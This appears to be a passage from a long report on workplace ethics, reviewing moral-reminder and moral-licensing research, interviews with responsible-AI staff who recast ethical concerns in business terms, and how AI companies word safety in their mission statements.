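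In the first experiment, each of 148 students led a team whose other two members, Pat and Sam, were fictitious. The leader could send a rival team an honest message, which would probably cost the leader's own team $18, or a lie, which would probably cost it only $3. Pat or Sam would deliver the message without knowing whether it was true. For half the leaders, Pat's introductory email ended with the line "Better to fail with honor than succeed by fraud."

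Of the leaders who saw the quotation, 46% lied, compared with 64% of those who didn't see it. Among the leaders who lied, 24% of those who had seen the quotation chose Pat as the messenger, compared with 55% of those who hadn't. In a later experiment, when the message involved no lie, leaders were as willing to use a team member with a moral quotation as one with a neutral quotation, so the liars were not simply avoiding a colleague who seemed pious.

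Two other experiments are more relevant to wrongdoing on an organisation's behalf, because the deceit would profit the participant's company. In one, 68 students played a senior executive who could ask a subordinate to falsify the accounts. This would raise profits, secure bonuses for everyone and improve the executive's own chances of promotion. Of those who saw the moral quotation, 29% asked for the false accounts, compared with 68% of those who saw a neutral one.

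The other experiment had participants run a tour company and tell a competitor how many tours they planned. About 21% misled the competitor after seeing the moral quotation and 35% after the neutral one, though the difference was only marginally significant. People who saw the moral quotation also agreed more strongly that their situation had moral aspects, averaging 5.6 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.0. This suggests that a reminder can work against ethical fading. But the comparison group's average was also well above the midpoint, so there was little fading even without the reminder.

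Desai and Kouchaki then surveyed 104 pairs of employees and supervisors in India. Employees who displayed religious images at their desks reported fewer unethical requests from their supervisors, and the supervisors thought them more moral. These employees may also have differed in other ways, such as having refused unethical requests before.

There are good reasons to doubt that a line in an email makes people this much more honest. The samples were small, and in the first three experiments the drop in lying was only just statistically significant. The reasoning also draws on a well-known 2008 experiment in which people cheated less after recalling the Ten Commandments. When many laboratories repeated that experiment for the *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, the reminder did not reduce cheating.

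The finding about Pat is easier to believe because it doesn't depend on a subtle reminder. A boss has an ordinary reason not to give a dishonest job to somebody who openly opposes fraud, since that person might refuse or report it. Desai and Kouchaki point out that the boss may still give the job to somebody else.

Pat's quotation came from a subordinate, so the leader could learn something from it about how that person might react. A leader can't learn this about anyone in particular from a mission statement that everyone repeats. The quotation also condemned fraud, the kind of wrong the leader was considering, whereas a mission statement about improving the world doesn't mention lying to a rival team.

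### Moral arguments that fit the mission

Sonenshein's students turned to economic reasons when they had to persuade a boss. *The money or the morals?* (Mayer, Ashford and colleagues, 2019), which Sonenshein co-wrote, concludes that moral language can influence managers more than economic language does, contrary to what employees tend to believe.

Michigan Ross' *Fostering Social Change at Work Takes More Than Money* reports that managers gave more time, money and attention to a social issue when the employee raising it used moral language that fitted the company's mission. Moral language alone was less effective, and so was economic language. The researchers first asked 141 working adults about times they had raised a social issue with management, then surveyed 88 pairs of employees and managers. The employees reported how far they had appealed to values, made a business case and tied the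 issue to the company's mission. The managers rated how persuasive the employees had been and how the organisation had responded.

The researchers think that a moral argument that fits the company's values works because managers expect to feel guilty if they do nothing. Mayer adds that an argument with no link to those values might backfire by showing how irrelevant the issue is to the company's main business. Rice Business' *How To Get Company Buy In For Your Cause* gives the example of a clean-water campaign, which wins support more easily from managers at a water utility than at a paper mill.

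The surveys can't show that the moral language caused the success. Employees may speak of values mainly to managers they already know will listen, and may describe the issue as part of the mission because the company was already sympathetic. The experiment avoided these problems and had the opposite result. In it, 170 adults imagined being supervisors at a manufacturing company and considered an employee's proposal for green technology. The economic argument did better than the moral one. Mayer suggests that the participants were acting out their idea of how a manager should decide, which may be true, but new managers probably have the same idea.

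These employees were also asking their companies to do some extra good, such as giving to a local charity or helping after a disaster. An employee who wants to delay a product is asking for something much more expensive, and is telling colleagues that their own work may hurt somebody. Mayer and colleagues' results give such an employee a reason to quote the mission, but they don't show that quoting it would win a delay.

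### How well moral licensing has held up

The first prediction depends partly on moral licensing being real, and the evidence for it has weakened considerably. In the original experiments, published in 2001, Monin and Miller found that people who had been given a chance to reject openly prejudiced statements were then more likely to favour a discriminatory choice when hiring. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, note that the original effect was large, at 0.87 standard deviations. A later Many Labs replication found an effect of only 0.15.

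A 2015 meta-analysis of 91 studies found an average moral licensing effect of 0.31. However, journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect than studies that don't, which inflates such averages. *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (Kuper and Bott, 2019) corrected for this with two methods. One gave an effect of 0.18 and the other -0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero.

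*Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) repeated studies drawn at random from the published literature. The repeated studies were run online, with samples two and a half times as large and with methods and analyses fixed in advance. Of the original findings, 73% had shown licensing. Of the 25 findings in the repeated studies, 8% showed licensing (two findings, one of them marginal), 72% showed no effect, and 20% showed moral consistency, in which people who have done something good go on to do more good.

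Defenders of licensing reply that online experiments remove its cause, which is being observed by others. In *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) combined 115 experiments and, after correcting for publication bias, found an effect of 0.51 when somebody could see what participants did and -0.01 when nobody could. In their view, people who have shown others that they are good can behave a little worse without losing their reputation. The observed and unobserved experiments may also differ in other ways, but an effect of observation would explain why so many online replications failed.

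It also makes List and Momeni's result harder to explain as moral licensing. Their workers were anonymous and at home, with no reputation to rely on, so by Rotella and colleagues' account they shouldn't have felt licensed at all. This makes it more likely that they cheated because they distrusted the employer or expected leniency.

Licensing by a mission would also be second-hand, because the company did the good deed. Rotella and colleagues excluded second-hand licensing from their analysis, so even their positive result doesn't cover an employee who takes credit for an employer's purpose. Bandura's theory and the research on identification therefore support the first prediction better than moral licensing does.

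### When each prediction should hold

None of these researchers compared different wordings of a mission. The conditions in the table are inferences from their studies, and some have much firmer support than others.

| Condition | Mission talk is more likely to excuse harm if | Mission talk is more likely to keep ethics in view if |
|---|---|---|
| What the mission names | It names only a benefit to deliver | It names a harm that the company itself could cause |
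| How it treats staff | It congratulates them on the good they do | It gives them a duty they have yet to fulfil |
| How staff see it | They think it is a way to get more work out of them | They believe the company means it |
| Who would be hurt | Outsiders, with the company gaining | The company itself |
| Who may interpret it | Only the leadership | Anyone who wants to object |

The wording of the mission is the easiest of these to check. *Moral appeals have a behavioral impact*, a University of Groningen summary of research on appeals to morality, reports that such appeals have a small average effect and rarely backfire. Appeals that stress what is wrong with failing to act work better than those that stress the moral benefits of acting, and Pat's quotation also named a wrong.

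The invented company's health assistant sometimes tells heart patients to stop a medicine they need. If the company's mission is to bring medical advice to everyone without a doctor, releasing the assistant on Monday serves the mission, and anyone who asks for three more weeks is obstructing it. If the mission is to give people medical advice that is safe to follow, the same person can cite it to support the delay. The company could still decide either way under both missions, but under the second, those who want to release on Monday have to justify it.

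The harm has to be one the company could cause. A mission to protect the public from somebody else's dangerous product also names a harm, but staff could use it to justify almost any shortcut that gets their own product out first.

The difference between congratulation and duty is more speculative. Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Susewind and Hoelzl in which people who thought about their progress towards a moral value later behaved worse, while those who thought about their commitment to it stayed consistent. But Donnelly and colleagues say nobody understands well when licensing gives way to consistency, and few licensing results survived their own replications.

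A company's pressure on its staff may matter as well as its sincerity. Chicago Booth describes research by Sam Yam and colleagues in which employees who helped coworkers because the company pushed them to felt more entitled afterwards, and this led to small misdeeds such as taking office property. If mission talk works the same way, requiring staff to profess the mission could do more harm than letting them take it up themselves.

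The suggestion that mission talk makes doubters look disloyal has the least direct evidence, because none of these experiments put a doubter in front of a committed group. The closest evidence is Walker's finding that political partisans trusted neutral speakers less than speakers who used their own side's language. Whether doubters look disloyal probably depends on who has the authority to say what the mission requires. In Mayer and colleagues' surveys, moral arguments succeeded when they fitted the mission, and a manager who can declare a safety objection off-mission can remove that advantage.

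## Interviews with ethics staff at technology companies

Large technology companies employ people to raise the kind of concern that the managers in Bird and Waters's study kept to themselves. The companies call this work "responsible AI", and it covers the fairness, safety and social effects of their AI products. Several of the people who do it have told interviewers that they take care not to speak in moral terms, though they might be expected to do so more than anyone else at the company.

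Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2025), in *RAI Advocacy*, interviewed 22 people who considered themselves advocates of responsible AI (RAI), 16 of them at the large company where two of the researchers worked. Only eight had RAI in their job descriptions. Six trained or advised product teams as volunteers, and the other eight raised the subject while doing other jobs. The researchers identified 14 strategies the advocates used to win colleagues over, such as recalling past embarrassments, pointing to company policy and showing how the work served business goals. Another was "strategically not using RAI language to make RAI happen".

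Duran and colleagues cite the moral mum effect to explain why people find it hard to voice ethical objections at work, but they did not measure it. The advocates in their study needed colleagues to do extra work, so they had more in common with Sonenshein's students, who had to persuade a boss, than with the people in Bisel and Kramer's experiment.

### Avoiding loaded words

One advocate avoided the term "responsible AI" with a product team and talked instead about "good UX" (user experience, or how well a product works for the person using it). Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, describe a similar habit in Kate, their name for a PhD student who had held ethics roles at several companies. Kate very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers because the words were loaded, and told product teams, "I'm here to help you make a better product."

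The words were loaded partly because product teams saw ethics staff as an obstacle. One advocate had heard someone say, "if we do that, the RAI people will not be happy". Another began work with a new team by promising, "I'm not here to block you."

"Ethics" also has four meanings inside a technology company, according to Data & Society's *Too Big a Word*: moral justice, the company's values, legal risk, and compliance, which includes the paperwork and testing that a product has to go through. When an advocate who has justice in mind proposes an ethics review, the engineers may expect a form to fill in. For *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) interviewed 75 people who worked with technology, mostly on AI. The task they most often called a chore was the paperwork for releasing a system, including its ethics questionnaire.

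Someone who avoids the term "responsible AI" may therefore be avoiding a reputation for bureaucracy, which isn't moral muteness. One advocate in Duran and colleagues' study dropped the official terms whenever people began arguing about them. The advocate instead asked the team to imagine three things going wrong in a year's time and work out how to reduce the risk. The team was still discussing harm without the label "harms modelling", probably in plainer words than before. By contrast, a colleague who hears "good UX" may not learn that anyone could get hurt.

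Another advocate showed a team the ethical side of a decision it had made, rather than hiding an ethical reason behind a product decision. The team had decided not to run AI on confidential emails, and the advocate pointed out that this was already a responsible AI measure because it protected people's privacy.

Business language doesn't always prevent offence. One advocate worked with managers to prepare a business argument for an executive that the company should care about responsible AI because its customers did. The executive kept bringing the conversation back to race and took the presentation as a claim that the technology was racist. Politeness theory suggests that people avoid moral words so that listeners don't feel accused, but this executive heard an accusation in a business argument.

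### Regulation, product quality and crises

Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, describe the translations more systematically. Between February and July 2023 they interviewed 26 people who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at eight technology companies. When these people wanted a product changed, they usually presented an ethical concern in one of three ways.

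| Narrative | How staff present the concern | Why a product team listens | What is hard to fit in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | A current or expected law requires the change | The company could face a lawsuit, a penalty or bad publicity | Harms that no law covers |
| Product quality | The product will work better, or more consistently, for its users | The change helps the team meet its own goals | Harms to small groups; fixes that make the team's figures worse |
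| Crisis | The problem is in the news or is plainly hurting people | The company wants it fixed quickly | Harms that have not yet happened or that nobody has reported |

The legal narrative worked best. One participant said that a single lawyer saying a regulation requires something overrides "any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". Ahlawat and colleagues think this is because a law makes an uncertain harm concrete. Ethics staff often have to argue about harms that may never happen or that are spread thinly over many people, while product teams discuss revenue and launch dates. When a law applies, ethics staff can point to a regulator the company must satisfy and a definite penalty if it doesn't.

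The lawyer's authority probably mattered as well. A lawyer can stop a launch, so colleagues have a reason to listen however the lawyer phrases the objection. Ethics staff seldom had any say in a product team's final decisions. An applied scientist who joined the work on a major launch recalled being told, in effect, that release was three months away and "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The interviews don't show whether an ethics employee who made the same legal argument without a lawyer's support would have done as well.

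Ethics staff also gained power during a crisis. One participant said they could then be "more heavy-handed in how we fix the model". An engineer built a way to distinguish kinds of sensitive content for high-risk periods, such as elections, and it grew into a broader project. But staff can usually appeal to a crisis only after something has gone wrong. Participants who worked on generative AI at different companies said that some problems that made the news after a release had been known beforehand, but nobody had prioritized fixing them. A company can decide to release a product even after people have noticed and discussed a problem, so neither muteness nor fading is needed to explain such a case.

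Ahlawat and colleagues call the overall result "minimum viable ethics". The phrase plays on "minimum viable product", the most basic version of a product that a company thinks worth releasing. In their account, ethics staff get changes made mainly when those changes also suit the company's lawyers, product goals or reputation.

### Concerns that fitted no narrative

A product manager who worked on fairness said that if a fairness problem carried no near-term legal risk and fixing it would seriously hurt the product's results, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today".

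Some participants said that as their teams shifted towards legal compliance, they had less time to explain to users how a system reached its decisions or to give users more control. One said the team was now doing right by the business and the regulators, but not by the people who would use the products.

The product quality narrative worked badly for small groups. An engineer wanted to promote better local content about civic life, but the product team saw little reason to help because this "little sliver of content" would not improve its main metrics. The narrative could also support a harmful fix, in which a company reduces its risk of embarrassment by blocking outputs that contain certain words for people's identities. One participant objected that this erases the people those words describe.

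Some interviewees had concerns that they could hardly express in product language. Several of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed described an ethical problem for which the right answer was to leave AI out of the feature. That answer is much harder to give after promising to help a team make a better product, or not to block it.

Having to put ethical concerns in numbers created a similar difficulty. Widder argues that engineers give ethics work more standing when it is expressed in figures and tend to discount concerns based on personal experience. One advocate in Duran and colleagues' study used figures effectively, showing executives a long-term fall in a measured problem, which was easier to present than a disaster that hadn't happened. Another had to tell a boss how much carbon a research proposal would save, which the advocate called "an impossible ask".

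Ali and colleagues give a clearer example of how a demand for figures can keep a company from acting on harm. An intern they call James worked at a company that made its money from engagement, meaning the time and attention people gave its platform. His team wanted to slow some activity on the platform to prevent harm. To convince the company, the team had to show that doing nothing would lose more money than slowing the activity. James saw no evidence that strong during his internship. The company carried on as before because nobody could prove the financial case, not because it had decided that the harm was acceptable.

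### Translating a concern or losing it

Ethics staff who talk about product quality may do so deliberately, or they may have come to think that ethics is only a matter of quality. Ahlawat and colleagues found both kinds, and cite five participants who said they built a business case to win over product teams. These five are good examples of moral muteness because they knew they were translating ethical concerns into business terms.

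Ahlawat and colleagues cite eight others who wholeheartedly equated AI ethics with a consistent user experience or with accuracy, meaning that a product does what its makers intend. This could be ethical fading, or it could be a considered and often sensible opinion. For example, a speech recogniser that fails for people with a particular accent is both a worse product and an unfair one.

At least two of the eight had plainly not lost sight of other moral issues. Ahlawat and colleagues number their participants, so readers can see what else each one said. One of the eight complained that ethics teams depended on "the whims of people in power and capitalist interests". Another was the person who objected to erasing identity words. The best test of the other six would be whether they object when a harmful change improves the product's figures. Someone who had only been translating still would,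 but someone who had undergone fading might not see a problem.

A director whom Ali and colleagues call Siva may be a better candidate for ethical fading. He didn't work on ethics, and they interviewed him to learn how others saw ethics staff. He said he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team and had never noticed an ethical problem close to or after a launch, because the company was "well-managed". Academics had repeatedly criticised the company's algorithms in his area for racial bias. Siva may have stopped noticing such problems, but he may also have disagreed with the critics or been careful in front of an outsider.

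Many product managers may never hear from ethics staff, whatever language those staff use. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers they knew at large technology firms whether their companies had a responsible AI team. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team.

*From Values to Frameworks* (Roberts and Zarrin, 2025) reports interviews with 11 people who developed, marketed or sold AI agents, systems that pursue goals with little human supervision. Each participant considered three hypothetical situations that grew more serious in stages. In one, an agent that sells products pressures people to decide quickly, and complaints soar, though it does nothing illegal. In another, an agent that assigns work turns out to favour men, younger people and people without children.

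Most participants rarely weighed values such as fairness, dignity and privacy, though the researchers had expected them to. Many reasoned instead from the law, company policy or business practice. One software engineer said that responsibility lies with the people who use a tool, and asked whether OneNote, a note-taking program, would be at fault if someone used it to plan a robbery. A product manager took the opposite view, saying, "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong."

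These answers suggest fading more strongly than silence in a meeting would. The interviewer, following a script, told participants that the subject was ethics and asked them to explain how they judged right and wrong, and they had no boss to persuade. But several of the questions were about what the participant's company should do, which invites a business answer. The remark about OneNote is also a moral claim, because it assigns blame. Bandura might describe it as a way of playing down one's own part in a harm, but the engineer had evidently thought about responsibility. Sorting the answers also depended on the interviewer's judgement, and the paper acknowledges that the interviewer's leaning towards value ethics may have affected it. The interviews, with only 11 people, show that some people who build and sell agents discuss ethical problems in business terms even when asked about ethics,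 but not that those people had stopped seeing the ethical side.

### What a team considers out of scope

Teams sometimes limit the subjects people may raise, whatever words they use. In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) studied this by having 16 people play a discussion game with teammates they already knew. Twelve came from three teams at two companies, and the other four were activists campaigning on policing and prison technology.

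In the game, called *What Could Go Wrong?*, players combine a card naming a technology, such as autonomous food delivery, with one naming a type of user or an event, such as a blind user or a plague of locusts, and discuss what might happen. Each team played for 90 minutes. The researchers then interviewed all but one of the players separately and asked how the game compared with their usual discussions of AI ethics.

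The company teams usually kept to concerns they considered within "scope". A team can set a concern aside as out of scope without having to argue that it is false or trivial. One participant recalled somebody raising the effect of large language models on the climate with colleagues who had been told to use the models, but the point fell "on deaf ears". Another discussed privacy and fairness with the whole team but spoke to only some of its members about AI replacing workers. Engineers sometimes dismissed a possible harm as an "edge case" that would never happen.

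Ethics procedures could also narrow the discussion. One participant said the company's internal tools used a set list of questions, such as whether a system used protected information about people, and put less emphasis on effects on society beyond the platform. Companies often introduce such lists to make concerns easier to raise. A list probably helps with the concerns it contains, but people may come to treat anything missing from it as someone else's responsibility.

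Participants also worried about how they would look. One woman, who had heard that she was "too negative" at work, was trying to be a "team player" and to save her disagreements for the matters she felt most strongly about. Another described large meetings at which colleagues greeted a new technology with a stream of approving emojis, which made it hard to object. Bird and Waters found the same fears about harmony and image among managers in the 1980s.

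One participant said that a big enough ethical problem stops being an ethical question and becomes a product question. If colleagues think this way, they will assume that anything still called "ethical" is fairly minor. An employee with a serious concern then has a good reason to call it something else.

The teams talked more freely during the game. In one session, a card about random crashes prompted a man to tell his teammates that he had once worked on a robot that killed its operator. He had never mentioned it to them before, although they worked on physical machines and often discussed safety.

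This contrast supports the claim that people say less at work than they believe, but the game also gave players new ideas. Some of what they said may have occurred to them only when they saw the cards, in which case they had not been holding it back. The separate interviews are better evidence of muteness. One participant, for example, had talked about the exploitation of workers during the game but would not have done so in front of managers. But two members of a team that played with its manager said afterwards that they had felt free to speak. Their job was to evaluate ethical issues, which may have made this easier.

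There was little sign that the freer talk would carry over into real work. A participant who had attended ethics training based on imaginary cases said people became defensive as soon as the discussion turned to their own projects. Widder and colleagues doubt that such games lead directly to changes in products. They think a game is more likely to help people find colleagues who share their concerns, so that they can raise those concerns together later.

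### The case for translating a concern

The best argument for translation is that it gets some problems fixed. Most of these employees had no power to stop a launch, so they needed reasons that would persuade the people who did. Ahlawat and colleagues found that privacy and civil rights laws had led some companies to set up teams, including ones to reduce unfairness in who is shown which advertisements. People who would otherwise not have seen those advertisements benefit even if the company acted only to avoid a lawsuit.

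The business reason is often also true. A chatbot that invents facts or insults people is a bad product, and businesses will be less willing to buy it. Dave, who worked in trust and safety and spoke to Ali and colleagues, often met engineers who feared that fairness work would make their models less accurate. In his experience it didn't, so showing them this was an honest answer to their objection.

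Translation can also partly succeed where a moral demand might have failed. An ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs in a generative AI product because people might misuse them. The product team refused to limit a feature it was keen to sell but accepted stricter limits elsewhere in the system. Whether this was a good result depends on how dangerous the unrestricted feature was, which isn't clear from the interview.

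### The case against

The argument against translating ethical concerns into product language is that it limits what people ask for. Ahlawat and colleagues report that ethics staff reduced their requests because they expected product teams to refuse. A company's records could then show that product teams accepted nearly every request, even though staff had never made the most important ones.

An ethical concern translated into business terms also depends on the business reason being true. One participant imagined a social media platform on which racial bias affected how much creators earned, and described this as a threat to customers' trust. If the company then found that customers didn't notice, the argument would fail, though the creators would still be underpaid. The same problem affects the earlier example of the engineer who objected to a feature because it might drive lonely users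 away.

The practice may also help muteness turn into fading. Frequent team reorganisations at technology companies make this more likely. James had three bosses in a three-month internship and couldn't find out what earlier staff had learned. After a few reorganisations, nobody may be left who knows whom a safeguard was meant to protect. None of the researchers followed a concern long enough to see whether this happens.

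The work is also hard on the people who do it. The advocates in Duran and colleagues' study put much effort into working out what would appeal to each audience, often on top of their ordinary jobs, and some doubted they could keep it up.

Neither side of the argument has good evidence about results. The interviewees were judging their own methods, and many of those Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed admitted that they knew little about how product teams made final decisions. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest that companies count how often they approve updates that fail a fairness measure. A company that also recorded how staff worded their objections could begin to compare moral and commercial arguments.

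Employees can use both business and moral language. They can argue for a change on grounds of quality in a meeting and write in the accompanying document who would get hurt without it. This would not help when a concern has no business case, but later readers would know why the change was made.

Some companies have tried teaching moral language directly. In *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination*, Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2023) describe more than 50 workshops at Google, where they worked, that aimed to help engineering teams recognise and discuss the ethics of their own projects. They observed that engineers were used to weighing simplicity against efficiency but had much less practice at weighing social and ethical values. Individuals with a moral concern often lacked the shared vocabulary or the confidence to discuss it with their team. If so, some of them use product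 language because it is the only language in which they know how to argue productively. Lange and colleagues explain the reasoning behind the workshops but leave the evaluation of their effectiveness to other research.

### From fairness to catastrophic risk

Researchers have now studied responsible AI staff extensively. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews 161 studies from six years and finds progress, but also limited training and uneven support from employers. The interviews described here mainly concern fairness, privacy and harmful content, and most took place at large firms. None of the researchers set out to study frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models. However, they kept most employers anonymous, so some interviewees may have worked at a frontier company.

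The interviewees were also unusual. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Duran and colleagues recruited people who already thought of themselves as advocates. These samples probably miss the most frightened employees, which would make muteness look rarer than it is, and also employees who raised a concern easily and forgot about it, which would make it look more common. The interviews can therefore show what kinds of translation take place, but not how often.

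Staff who worry about catastrophic risk might find the three business narratives less useful than fairness staff do. A company can measure whether a product works worse for one group of its users, but it has no comparable way to measure a disaster that has never happened, and many of the victims might not be its customers. The crisis narrative would come too late. That leaves the law, which may offer more help than it did when Ahlawat and colleagues did their interviews in 2023, before the European Union passed its AI Act. Staff at some frontier companies can also appeal to a mission that already mentions safety, though how much this helps depends partly on the mission's wording.

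## How AI companies word their missions

Employees who want to use their company's mission to support a safety objection need wording they can quote. OpenAI's wording has changed several times, and the changes are public because the nonprofit that founded the company must describe its mission on a US tax return each year. Simon Willison (2026) collected the statements for 2016 to 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*. These statements have some legal weight because the tax authority can use them to judge whether a nonprofit should keep its tax exemption.

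### OpenAI's tax returns, 2016 to 2024

| Tax year | Main change | Wording on safety | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | Original statement | Wants to help the world build "safe AI technology" | Yes |
| 2018–19 | Drops the wish to share plans and capabilities openly | Same | Yes |
| 2020 | "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity" | Same | Yes |
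| 2021 | Advancing "digital intelligence" becomes building "general-purpose artificial intelligence" | Will itself "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Yes |
| 2022–23 | Adds "safely" before "benefits humanity" | Both "safely" and "safe AI technology" | Yes |
| 2024 | Replaces everything with one sentence | None | No |

In the 2024 sentence, OpenAI's mission is to ensure "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

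Every OpenAI mission statement before 2024 mentioned safe AI technology, though the word "safely" appeared only in the returns for 2022 and 2023. OpenAI therefore removed a commitment that was older than that word. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, incorrectly reports that "safely" had appeared in every filing before its removal.

The 2021 revision attracted less notice, though it arguably changed the meaning more than the addition of "safely" did a year later. OpenAI had previously aimed to advance AI in the way "most likely" to benefit humanity, which left room for failure. From 2021 it said it was building AI "that benefits humanity", as if benefit were a feature of the product. OpenAI also took on more responsibility by promising to develop safe technology itself.

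Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 in November 2024 and the return for 2024 a year later. In the 2024 return, OpenAI left safety out of its mission, but the description of its activities still refers to AI "that safely benefits humanity" and lists a new safety and security committee, outside testing of its models and grants for safety research.

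OpenAI has since filed a return for 2025. The New York Times report on it, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), covers the nonprofit's finances. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still gives the one-sentence mission on its website, and adds that benefiting humanity "also means preparing for the challenges advanced AI brings". "Challenges" is a mild, unspecific word, and the sentence doesn't identify who would face them.

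### What the loss of "safely" changed

Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, noticed the new wording while reviewing the 2024 return. He thinks the changes "explicitly signal" that OpenAI now puts profits ahead of the safety of its products. The timing partly supports this. In late 2024 investors put in $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional for-profit business. OpenAI agreed on the new structure with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, a few weeks before Altman signed the return.

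"Explicitly" is too strong, because OpenAI wrote nothing on the form about its priorities. The two deletions may have different explanations. Once outside investors and employees owned most of the company, OpenAI could hardly keep describing its mission as unconstrained by a need for financial return, so dropping that clause made the statement more accurate. "Safely" had not become inaccurate in the same way. However, OpenAI took the new sentence from its 2018 Charter, where it already lacked the word, so perhaps nobody singled out "safely" for removal.

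OpenAI says, in an account Gioino quotes, that it reworded the mission and meant to pursue it mainly by trying to build "safe AGI" and spreading the benefits widely. It says the words and approach changed "to serve the same goal". This explains where the sentence came from but not why the tax return no longer mentions safety.

OpenAI's Charter remains much more specific than its tax return. In the Charter, OpenAI worries that a race to build AGI could leave no time for adequate safety precautions. It promises to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Someone who read only the tax return would get a misleading impression of what OpenAI has said about risk.

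Ebrahim's more practical objection is that outsiders will find it hard to hold the company's boards to safety if the mission doesn't mention it explicitly. The mission matters legally because, according to OpenAI's return, each related organisation is "legally bound to pursue the Organization's mission". The restructuring agreement also requires the for-profit company's board to consider only the mission, not financial matters, when it deals with safety and security. That rule would be strong if the mission called for safety, but directors now have to infer the requirement from the word "benefits". A director who wants an early launch can point out that early launches bring benefits too.

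The agreement also gives a safety committee powers that could include halting a release, which would protect the public better than any wording in a mission statement. But Ebrahim points out that all but one of the directors sit on both boards, so they are largely overseeing themselves. The effect of the new wording, if any, depends on how the directors use those powers, which a tax return doesn't show.

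### Who the missions mention

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta describe their purposes in similar terms. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a business that must weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' interests. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) quotes that purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Google DeepMind says its mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in a 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, that the company's AI group aims to bring personal superintelligence to everyone. By superintelligence he means AI that surpasses human intelligence.

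| Company | Does it name a harm? | Does it say who would suffer? | Does a commitment follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 return | No | No; "all of humanity" benefits | None in the mission; the Charter promises to help a safer rival |
| Anthropic, legal purpose | No | No; "humanity" benefits | A duty to balance the purpose against shareholders' interests |
| Google DeepMind, mission | No | No; humanity benefits | None beyond "responsibly" |
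| Meta, Zuckerberg's letter | Only "safety concerns", plus job losses from other companies' approach | Workers, in the case of job losses | To be rigorous about reducing risks and careful about what it makes freely available |

None of the three short missions mentions anyone the company might hurt. This is only weak evidence that the companies are hiding something, because all kinds of organisations word their missions this way. A hospital's mission is to heal the sick, and nobody expects it to mention surgical errors.

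The wording still matters because an employee who wants to object to a launch can quote "safely" or "responsibly" if the mission includes them. "Benefits humanity" is much easier to satisfy, since a product that helps millions of people and kills a few may benefit humanity overall. "All of humanity" might be more demanding if it means that everyone has to gain, but OpenAI's earlier wording was clearer about who should benefit, because it promised to distribute the benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible.

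Of the four texts, only Zuckerberg's letter describes a recognisable harm. He contrasts Meta's approach with that of others in the industry who, in his account, want to automate all valuable work and leave people to live on handouts. Meta's staff could cite this as a reason to release their own product sooner. He is much vaguer about Meta's own risks. He writes that superintelligence will raise novel safety concerns, but doesn't say what could go wrong or for whom.

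### Dario Amodei on writing about hope

Mission statements are too short to show why a company chose one word over another. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explains his choice of words at some length in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay about how good the future could be if AI goes well. He predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10.

Amodei begins by explaining why he and Anthropic usually talk more about AI's risks than its benefits. He thinks market forces will bring many of the benefits anyway, whereas people can still do a lot to change the risks. He worries that AI companies look like propagandists when they praise their products' benefits, and he dislikes leaders who talk as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation. He also prefers "powerful AI" to "AGI" to avoid what he calls "sci-fi" baggage. He then argues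 that people need an inspiring picture of the future as well as warnings.

Amodei explains all this, so he has evidently not lost sight of the risks. The essay is not a case of moral muteness either, because he states his concern openly. It partly resembles issue crafting, because he picks words he expects his audience to take seriously, but he tells readers that he is doing so.

Amodei avoids science-fiction language because it puts off serious people, but this may make it harder for others to use vivid terms. Carol Cohn found it similarly hard to use the word "peace" among nuclear strategists. The essay is also addressed to the public, so Amodei's openness in it doesn't establish that his staff discuss a particular model's dangers as freely.

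### Catastrophe in Anthropic's prospectus

In October 2026, Anthropic had to describe the same risks under quite different rules when it published the filing required of US companies before they first sell shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that the company acknowledges this concern exists even "within our organization".

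The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing is about 69,800 words long. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compares this with 15,600 words in Meta's filing when it went public. Companies write these sections to tell investors how their investment might lose money, so they present most dangers as dangers to the business. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quotes a typical example, in which Anthropic warns that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. This, it says, could make safety incidents, regulation and reputational damage more likely and "could adversely affect our business".

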